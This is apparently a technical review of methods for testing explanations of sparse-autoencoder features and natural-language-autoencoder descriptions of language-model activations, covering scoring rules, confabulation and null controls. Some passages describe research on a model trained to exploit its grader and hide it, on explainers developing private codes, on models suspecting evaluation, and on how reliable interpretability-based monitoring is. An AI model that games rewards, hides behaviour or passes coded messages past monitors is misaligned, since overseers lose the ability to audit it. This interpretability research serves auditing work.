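Nobody can list rivals by hand for millions of features, so one shortcut is to borrow passages from similar features. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI took the ten features closest in direction to the one under test and used the top ten passages from each as negatives. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to roughly chance, and rose again as the borrowed passages came from less similar features. The drop is probably exaggerated, because similar features often fire on the same passages. EleutherAI did not remove those, so the feature under test may have fired on some of the "negatives".

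*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a test that avoids this problem. For each of several similar features, or neighbours, the tester picks pairs of passages in which one passage activates only the feature under test and the other activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the reader, using the description, gives the higher probability to the passage that activates the feature under test. The paper does not run the test, but it estimates that using eight neighbours and four pairs each would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score.

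A public set of 722 features labelled by experts shows why tests of specific claims might be needed. The set has only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features share theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 features. Many of these are in different layers, and two features in different layers could respond to exactly the same words, in which case no description of their inputs could tell them apart. But the experts noted that some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra and others in scientific writing, and they left those differences out of the label.

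The paper also suggests an option that needs less compute, which is to divide a description's detection score by the number of features that share the description. This would be easy to game, because adding any unusual phrase makes a description unique.

A tester can also look for sentences that resemble those that make the feature fire. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose negatives this way and report that existing explanations tend to be too broad. They also split each explanation into components and revise it step by step, exploring alternatives in a tree. Splitting should help because a counterexample such as "please stop" can then count against one condition while the tester keeps the rest.

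Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested features that other methods had identified as representing reasoning. They inserted tokens associated with a feature into other text to see whether the words alone activated it, and had a language model construct counterexamples. They found no genuine reasoning features among those they analysed. The published version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, covers 22 configurations across several model families.

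Counterexample search is better for improving descriptions than for grading them. If a description is right about 99% of passages, someone who tries 500 of them at random has a 99% chance of finding an error, and a deliberate search will find one sooner. A single counterexample is therefore weak evidence about quality unless the tester also knows how common such cases are. Once the explainer has revised the description to fit a counterexample, that passage no longer tests the description, so the final score must come from passages that played no part in the revision.

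### New passages written to order

A tester can also have a model write sentences that fit the description and check whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* examined the label "web development instructions", which failed this kind of test. The pass mark determines how much the test puts a description at risk. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The description passes if average activation is higher on the first five. Suppose each sentence written from a broad description has a one-in-five chance of activating the feature, and the neutral ones never do. One activation is then enough to pass, and the chance of getting at least one from five sentences is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Scoring the description by how many of the five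 sentences activate the feature would be a much harder test.

When a feature doesn't fire on a sentence that fits its description, the problem may be the description or the feature itself. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these causes in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing features without descriptions. They give GPT-4.1-mini a set of 15 passages that activate a feature and ask for ten similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages that activate it.

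Tian and colleagues tried this on an autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when their example passages were shortened. Of the 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. They say that "many interpretable features" have poor sensitivity, but 82 is about 6% of the 1,347. The true share could be higher, because they suspect their filters favour simple features.

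Human raters then judged 62 of the new passages on which features had failed to fire. They called 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. So the model had written suitable text, as far as the raters could tell. But a rater who has seen a few sentences with "don't stop" might well accept "can't stop" as more of the same. If so, the feature failed to fire because of a condition nobody had noticed, not because it is unreliable.

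In their preliminary runs, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new passages *less* likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were too general. They give no figures, but the result suggests comparing passages modelled on a feature's examples with passages written from its description. If the feature fires on nine in ten of the first kind but only three in ten of the second, the description has lost information that the examples contain. If it fires on three in ten of both, better wording may not help.

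### Predicting what a feature does

All of these tests concern when a feature fires. A standard objection is that even a perfect description of when a feature fires doesn't tell us what it does once it has fired. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on sentences about business and competition, but makes the model write about war when turned up. The two topics are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but nobody could predict this effect from a description of when the feature fires.

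The output test checks a description of a feature's effects by turning the feature up while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". It repeats this with two other random features. A judging model is given the description and the three sets of texts and must pick the set that matches, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. Descriptions based on the words a feature promotes usually did better on this test, while those based on the passages that activate it usually did better on the input test, with gaps as large as 15–30%. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

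The output test has the same weakness as a detection test with random negatives. "Conflict" would probably distinguish the war feature from two random ones as easily as "war" would. The rival texts should come from features with similar effects, such as those for sport or crime.

Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, drops the rival features and measures how much the altered text points to the explanation z:

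S = average of [log p(z | text with the feature turned up) − log p(z | ordinary text)].

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the explanation's wording after reading the text. The difference resembles the log-ratio measure of confirmation, except that it uses the probability of a sentence being written rather than the probability of its being true. A phrase like "various words" should gain almost nothing, because it is no more likely after one text than after another. Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only at equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes a model repeat itself, and almost any feature then becomes easy to describe.

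Real explanations beat randomly assigned ones on this score. Across features, the score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. One feature with a detection score of 0.6 makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. A low detection score can therefore mean that the explainer described the feature's inputs when it should have described its effect on the model's output.

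Even a correct prediction about an intervention may not reveal how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and others, who edited activations along a direction that mixed two components. One component tracked a concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could change the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first to the second and changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using. An intervention can also miss a feature the model does use, because a model with a backup route may give the same answer after someone switches that feature off.

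The objection is right, but firing tests are still useful because "fires on business competition" and "promotes talk of war" are separate claims that need separate tests. Tests of what a feature promotes are the ones needed for steering a model. An auditor checking whether a model registered "please stop" needs to test what the feature fires on, and also needs evidence about the feature's effects if they want to know whether it mattered.

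### Predicting behaviour when the prompt changes

The most practical effects test changes the prompt rather than the feature. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model and runs experiments to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function, randomNum(max, min), saying that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when the real range is 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the system renamed the parameters a and b.

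Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are good hard negatives because each was a hypothesis that the investigating system had selected for testing.

Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In one condition it saw only the transcript, and in three others it could also use a tool that read the target model's activations. One tool listed the 15 most active sparse autoencoder features at chosen tokens, with their automatic descriptions. The other two answered questions about activations or described them in free text.

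None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools sometimes changed the prediction, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where their output was irrelevant or misleading. The output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which were already in the transcript, but rarely connected them. The free-text tool's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had changed the behaviour.

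We can't tell from this experiment whether any particular feature description was too broad, because the descriptions, the features and the way Opus used them could each be responsible for the result. The experiment does show that a description can be relevant, and even correct, without adding anything to what a reader could already see, which is why the comparison with a transcript-only predictor matters. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in published safety assessments lack this comparison. They also caution that the behaviours they tested are simpler than those auditors care most about, and that anyone with access to the model could just run the edited prompt. They still advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

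### Controls that a useless explanation should fail

A null control is a candidate explanation known to be worthless, such as an empty description or one that belongs to another feature. If it passes, the test is broken. Chen's rules that ignore the explanation and untrained networks are both null controls. Tests of effects also need null controls. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, while trained ones scored 0.72.

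*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) opens with an example from physics. Scientists often replace a complicated system with a few summary variables and accept the summary if it predicts its own future. A summary that maps every state to zero resembles a vague explanation. It predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed on every system once the researchers also required the summary to preserve chosen facts about the original.

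The same paper then asks what happens when a test rejects all the null controls. The researchers trained autoencoders at four places in small Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when it fired. A label passed if the token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null controls failed, including random directions and scrambled features. (With only 16, the test could still be letting through one worthless feature in six.)

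The next test removed the contribution of each feature that had passed from the model and checked whether this hurt predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of 405 features, versus 0.5% for comparison features with similar activity but different labels. So the labels were informative, but more than half failed to predict the effect of removing the feature.

The intervention itself may have caused some of those failures. The researchers also tested directions constructed to affect the labelled token, and in the larger model the test often got these wrong. In the smaller model, it detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the labels. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the labels overall. Because the labels were single tokens, none of these percentages should carry over directly to written explanations.

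A bigger problem for specificity is that a broad description can too easily beat null controls, like Chen's shuffled explanations. Broad descriptions need to be compared with a closer control. A tester can delete "after 'don't' or 'won't'" from the full description and score what remains. If the score doesn't fall, either the detail adds nothing or the test contains nothing that depends on it. A tester can also reverse a detail, as Zhang and Wang did when they swapped the strong and weak triggers in their synthetic features. This use of edited explanations as controls is an inference from their experiment, and nobody seems to have made it standard in feature scoring.

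Testing many features creates another difficulty. With a 5% risk of error per feature, an autoencoder with 131,000 worthless features would yield about 6,550 apparent successes. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applies the betting approach to tests that switch features off, and limits the expected share of accepted features that are false discoveries. Under the rule Khera uses, accepting 10,000 of 131,000 features with a 5% limit would require each bettor to turn $1 into at least 131,000 / (0.05 × 10,000) = $262. That is 8 bits of evidence, compared with 4.3 when testing a single feature.

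### Grading specificity directly

Asking a judge whether an explanation is specific would be simpler. In 2024, Anthropic researchers led by Adly Templeton had a language model rate how well a feature's proposed meaning matched passages on which the feature fired. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on a similar scale with four options, from "not related to the text" through "vaguely related" and "incomplete" to a full description of the activation.

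Such a rubric catches descriptions that are loosely worded or off topic. But if raters see only passages on which the feature fires, the rubric measures recall, and the description "the word 'stop'" deserves the top score on every passage. Templeton's group nevertheless called the property specificity, meaning that the concept is present whenever the feature is active.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect the virtues that philosophers look for in a theory and define most of them with formulas rather than a rubric. They require an explanation to be falsifiable, meaning that it makes testable predictions. They also require it to give a causal account, so a description of when a feature fires would not count as a full mechanistic explanation on its own.

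Their *precision*, which is unrelated to the precision in the earlier tables, measures how sharply an explanation E concentrates its predictions:

Prec(E) = expected value of log P(x | E), assuming that E is true.

One can compute precision for a feature, but for a calibrated reader it is the logarithmic penalty with the sign changed, so it adds nothing to that score. For other readers, precision measures only confidence, so a false description that names 100 passages with complete certainty has a precision of 0, the highest possible value.

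The idea of being *hard to vary* comes from the physicist David Deutsch. A good explanation should get worse if someone tinkers with it, whereas a bad one can absorb any awkward result with a small adjustment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would increase

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E),

where x is the data the explanation was fitted to and k(E) measures its complexity. This has the same form as a score that charges for length. The table applies it to the "stop" feature, with an arbitrary charge of 5 bits per word. The reader knows how often each description is right and ignores the remark about dialogue.

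| Description | Words | log P, 1,000 passages | hv, 1,000 passages | hv, without the 30 plain "stop" passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −80.8 | −80.8 | −80.4 |
| "stop" | 1 | −32.5 | −37.5 | −5.0 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 3 | −37.6 | −52.6 | −52.4 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 | 0 | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| Same, especially in dialogue | 8 | 0 | −40.0 | −40.0 |

On all 1,000 passages, the exact description scores highest, and both trimming it and padding it lower the score. But if the penalty were above about 8 bits per word, the single word "stop" would score highest. The result also depends on what counts as a small edit, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define only informally. Getting from the exact description to "stop" takes four deletions, so under a strict definition the test might never compare the two.

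The choice of passages matters even more. Without the 30 plain "stop" passages, "stop" is the hard-to-vary description, because adding the correct condition makes it 20 bits longer and doesn't improve any prediction.

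## What goes wrong when detail is rewarded?

When a test uses good negatives and a logarithmic score, vague explanations score badly, so training on it pushes an explainer strongly toward being specific but less strongly toward being right. The best evidence for this comes from systems that describe a whole activation (the full list of numbers at one token) instead of a single feature. Training rewards these systems for informative text, but most of their claims are false or unsupported, a problem researchers call confabulation.

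### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced these systems at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the explainer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes four or five short snippets about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the snippets and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z the text and ĥ(z) the rebuilt version, both copies train to minimise the average of

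‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

Papers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained. This is 0 for a system that always predicts the average activation and 1 for one that reproduces every activation exactly.

An untrained explainer writes nonsense, so Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The explainer and reconstructor first train on these guesses, which brings their score to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the explainer when the reconstructor comes close to the original activation, while a penalty keeps the writing near its original style. This raises the score to 0.6–0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to what the activation represents.

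The text can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and its explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In another test, auditing agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. Its makers had trained it to exploit flaws in its grading system and hide this. With a natural language autoencoder, agents could find the cause without seeing the training data. But this kind of free-text tool failed to improve predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with edited prompts.

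### Themes are right more often than details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in each explanation and compare them with the text the model had been reading. The text supported claims about its theme more often than claims about specifics. For example, the explanation for a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested the method in July 2026 and found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 system's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about entities such as people and places and 24% of its claims about details.

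More detailed claims are less likely to be true, so the direction of this result is expected. But that doesn't explain why an explainer keeps stating details.

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim on the right topic worsened it more than removing an irrelevant one, though both differences were noisy. True claims were also more likely to recur at several neighbouring tokens, so they advise people to read for repeated themes and to distrust individual facts.

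### Good reconstructions from false text

Zhang and Turner tested how accurate the starting text must be for the method to work. They used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a fifth of the usual documents. They asked Claude to write the starting text for two systems, using its best guesses for one and implausible guesses for the other. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each system's claims about 1,000 new texts.

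| | Best guesses | Implausible guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Variance explained after | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The second system rebuilt activations almost as well as the first but made less than a tenth as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning also made the first system's claims less plausible, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on Claude models.

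The implausible text contained some truth. Even when Claude invented things, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word seems to account for much of the activation. When Zhang and Turner started a system on only the final paragraph of each explanation, which deals with the last token, it reached 0.67. Another possibility is that the false claims vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn.

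Training does remove some padding. In a third run, every starting explanation ended with a remark that Carthage must be destroyed, and training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. Because the remark was always the same, it couldn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, whereas a wrong name can help if the explainer tends to use it for certain texts and not for others.

### Measuring usefulness and truth separately

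Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tracked three qualities of these explanations during training. One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did all the judging, but it saw different material each time:

- For *usefulness*, it saw the explanation and a question. It had to classify the source text in twelve ways (by topic or tense, for instance), pick the true continuation from ten candidates, or predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
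- For *support*, it saw the explanation and the source text, split the explanation into single claims, and checked each one. The share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support is the "assertion risk".
- For *writing*, it saw only the explanation and counted unclear wording, contradictions and filler.

The four systems that Anthropic released for open models had assertion risks between 76% and 93%, and more than half of their text consisted of such claims. Yet the judge classified the source correctly 79–86% of the time and found the right continuation 97–99% of the time.

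An explanation can get the details wrong and still convey what kind of information a passage contains. For example, one source text gives the real name of a performer, Jonn Hart, as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a judge could still tell that the passage gives somebody's real name, and two of them end in "-ell", as Grizzell does.

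Lek and colleagues also trained their own systems on three open models. As reconstruction improved, usefulness improved too, but assertion risk and writing defects got worse. An index averaging assertion risk and writing defects correlated with the variance explained at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. These measures all change over the same training run, so the correlations don't show that one change caused the other.

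Assertion risk compares an explanation with the text, not with the model's internals. A model reading about a dynasty may well represent a king whom the text doesn't name, and an explanation that mentions him would count as unsupported. Some "unsupported" claims could therefore be correct reports of what the activation contains, though the three wrong names for Jonn Hart are still errors.

### Gain over nothing and gain over a near miss

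To test whether explanations convey more than a topic, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts and wrote a question that the two answer differently. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words, but they differ on who lent the book. The judge chose between the two answers with the right explanation, with the other text's explanation, and with none. Using the logarithmic penalty on the correct answer, they define

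gain = penalty with no explanation − penalty with the right one,

mismatch = penalty with the other text's explanation − penalty with none.

Their main measure, hard-negative separation, is the sum of the two. An explanation that mentions only that somebody lent a book scores zero.

Without an explanation, the judge could only guess between two answers, so the gain can't exceed one bit. Converted to bits, the gain rose during training from 0.27–0.42 to 0.45–0.71, depending on the model. The mismatch, which has no upper limit, rose much further, from 0.63–1.20 to 1.31–2.68.

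This makes the separation a poor target for training, for a reason that follows from the definitions but that Lek and colleagues don't discuss. Each explanation in a pair also serves as the hard negative for the other text. Averaged over the pair, the separation therefore equals the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives to the right answer, and that is not a proper score. Suppose the judge picks the right answer 80% of the time:

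| Stated probability | Average gain (bits) | Average separation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (honest) | 0.28 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.34 | 3.98 |

An explainer could raise the separation, but not the gain, by sounding more certain without conveying anything new. The gain rose in all three models, so the explanations became more informative while becoming less accurate.

### How a mostly false claim earns credit

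Untested details cost a logarithmic score nothing, as in the tacking problem. Confabulated details can do even better and raise the score.

Suppose a text is about one of ten kings, all equally likely, and the explainer names the right one 28% of the time. (The situation is invented, but 28% is the rate for entities above.) A reader who has learned how reliable the explainer is will give the named king a probability of 0.28 and each of the others 0.08. Compared with an explanation that mentions only "a king", the average gain is

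0.28 × log₂(0.28/0.1) + 0.72 × log₂(0.08/0.1) = 0.18 bits.

The explainer is rewarded for naming a king even though the name is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. A reader who trusts the explanation and gives the named king a probability of 0.9 loses 1.4 bits on average from the same sentence.

The reconstructor trains alongside the explainer, so it can learn how reliable each kind of statement is. A human auditor hasn't had that training and may simply believe an explanation that names Jungjong. Writing "possibly Jungjong" would warn the auditor that the name could be wrong, but it wouldn't help a reconstructor that has already learned to give names less weight.

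The same arithmetic applies to any score that corrects a reader's probabilities with a conversion table. The correction stops the reader's overconfidence from distorting the score, but it also removes the explainer's penalty for stating guesses as facts.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much individual claims matter by replacing them one at a time with false ones. Across 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released system for Qwen, the replacement noticeably worsened the reconstruction only about 2% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations but failed when he masked their content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject and hardly at all on particular facts.

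In small artificial settings, where Dingeto knew every fact, all five standard training runs also produced private codes. These are false statements that the reconstructor has learned to use, as if two people had agreed that "mirror" means "key". To expose them, Dingeto gave the same text to a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed useful.

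Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden messages when they paraphrased explanations or translated them into French. Those tests would detect a message hidden in word order or style, but probably not a code like Dingeto's, because paraphrasing or translating a false claim doesn't remove it.

### A reward that responds to more than the average

Squared error has another weakness, since it tests only the average of what a reader expects. Lek and colleagues prove this for activations, which these systems scale to length 1. If the reconstructor's prediction u also has length 1, then

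‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u.

Let μ be the average of all the activations that would lead the explainer to write z. The expected error is then 2 − 2μ·u. The best prediction points in the same direction as μ, so

lowest expected error = 2 − 2‖μ‖.

An extra detail that leaves μ unchanged does not improve the score, no matter how many activations it rules out. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Learning that it points east or west rules out half the possibilities, which provides one bit of information. But east and west cancel out, so the average is still zero and the lowest expected error is still 2.

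Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards an approximation to log p(h | z), the log-probability of the real activation given the explanation. To estimate it, they add random noise to the activation at many strengths and train the reconstructor to predict the noise using the text. The total error gives a lower bound on the log-probability, apart from a constant that is the same for every explanation of that activation. In the compass example, "east or west" now scores about one bit higher than no information. This reward is close to the information gain described earlier, applied to a whole activation instead of one feature.

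The table compares the two rewards. Usefulness is the average score over the three kinds of question, and writing defects are counts per explanation.

| Model | Reward | Usefulness | Assertion risk | Text taken up by such claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 84.1% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Likelihood | 83.3% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Squared error | 87.6% | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 |
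| Gemma 3 12B | Likelihood | 88.3% | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Squared error | 82.4% | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Likelihood | 81.1% | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 |

Assertion risk is 8–17 points lower with the likelihood reward, and usefulness drops little or not at all. The source text still doesn't support most of the claims, which is unsurprising because a logarithmic score also rewards naming a king when the guess is better than chance.

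It is less clear why the new reward helps as much as it does. The proof shows that squared error ignores some true information, not that it favours false information. Flow-NLA also differs in other ways, such as scoring explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the latest one. Lek and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

The first attempt used the energy score, which compares the real activation with samples that the reconstructor generates. Although the energy score is also a proper scoring rule, the samples became too similar to one another as training went on, so the reconstructor's forecasts became overconfident. Outside the 64 main directions of variation, the samples' variance fell from 96% of the correct value to 78%, even as the average prediction improved.

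### Rewarding the share of claims that are true

Rewarding explainers for the proportion of their claims that are true would discourage false detail, but it would bring vagueness back, because the explainer picks the claims and could stick to safe ones. Lek and colleagues measure nearly this proportion, with a method adapted from FActScore, a tool for checking facts in long texts, but they use it only for evaluation. At the rates for Opus 4.6, if an explanation made one claim each about a theme, an entity and a detail, 39% of its claims would be plausible on average. Leaving out the entity and the detail would raise that to 64%, and claiming only that the text contains words would raise it to 100%.

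An explainer can also change what counts as a claim. Dingeto rewarded an explainer for clauses that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. The explainer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

So a score needs both information and truth, and there are several ways to combine them. Here are three invented explainers, with averages over many activations:

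| | Vague | Careful | Inventive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per explanation | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| True claims | 2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Share of claims that are true | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Gain (bits) | 1.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Gain × share true | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Gain, or 0 if under 80% true | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Gain − 0.5 bits per false claim | 1.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

The share of true claims ranks the vague explainer first, and the gain ranks the inventive one first. All three combinations rank the careful one first, but some are easier to cheat than others.

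Multiplying the gain by the share of true claims rewards padding, and so does setting a minimum share. If the inventive explainer adds 24 trivial truths, such as "the text is in English", 80% of its claims are true. It then passes the minimum with a gain of 8 bits, and its product rises to 6.4, which is higher than the careful explainer's. Subtracting a penalty for each false claim avoids this, because adding true claims doesn't reduce the penalty. But the size of the penalty is arbitrary, and if it is below about 0.3 bits per false claim, the inventive explainer again scores higher.

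A fixed penalty for each false claim also encourages merging claims, because a judge might count four false details in one sentence as a single error. Penalizing each false claim by its information content in bits would help, because merging wouldn't lower the total, but the tester would then need a prior probability for every claim.

A truth check is necessary in any case, because a fixed set of questions about the source text can miss invented details. The questions reveal what an explanation leaves out, but an explanation that invents a king loses no points if no question asks about kings. Checking the explanation's own claims would catch the invented king, but not the omissions. Lek and colleagues report the two results separately, which at least shows whether an explainer tends to omit details or invent them. They also warn that training explainers against the source text would pull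 explanations away from what the activation alone contains.

### Claims about what the model is doing

Checking claims against the text works only for claims about the text. Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation from assertion risk, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied only false claims about the input. But the claims that matter most to auditors concern the model's own processing. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method in its subtitle as turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

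Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, because a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. In their example, an explanation lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the trigger words. Replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness can pick out a suspect without knowing what the suspect did.

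The deletion experiment at Anthropic isn't evidence against this argument, because every deleted claim was about the input. Editing explanations provides stronger evidence. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model gave even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and rebuilt the activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation, and odd answers became more common.

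Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word points to a state that affects the choice. They deny that this makes the state a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions, or a plain tendency towards even numbers, might respond the same way. That seems right. But their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to the descriptive part goes too far, because they also grant that descriptive words can affect the reconstruction.

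Evaluators could put identifying claims and descriptive claims in separate fields, and test a sample of the descriptive ones by changing the activation and observing the effect on the model's behavior. They could also treat the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones. For the released systems, they would start by assuming at least a 76% chance that a claim about the model's processing is wrong or unfounded.

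Some of these claims are very hard to test, such as that a model privately suspects it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this one indirectly. They found that explanations mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and that making the prompts more realistic did not increase these mentions and usually reduced them. Šekrst and Geld reply that the underlying state might only track how artificial a prompt looks.

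Dingeto's proposal is to change the model so that some claims become checkable. During training, simple linear readouts learn to recover chosen facts from the activations, and the model's own weights adjust to keep those facts recoverable. An auditor can later train a fresh readout and compare it with the explanation. Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with the presence of certain words as the chosen facts:

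| | Ordinary model | Model with readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated words that were really in the text | 6% | 44% |
| AUC for separating true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Same, after an adversary edits lies into the text | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The adversary removed about 87% of the usual penalty for lying by choosing lies that kept the reconstruction score high. The readout still detected the lies because it reads the activation, which doesn't change when someone edits the explanation.

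With this method, the explainer no longer chooses which claims get checked, and for 64 chosen words, any harm to the model's predictions was too small to distinguish from zero. But the method covers only the chosen facts, and the readouts gave no advantage for words outside the list. Applying it to a finished model requires more training, and a fact that a readout can recover may play no part in the model's behaviour. More than half of the words in the explanations were still wrong.

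Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards work with near-term uses in safety. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more. Anthropic already bases some of its live monitoring on tools that put activations into words, but as of December 2026 the team did not consider these tools reliable enough to be its main safeguard.
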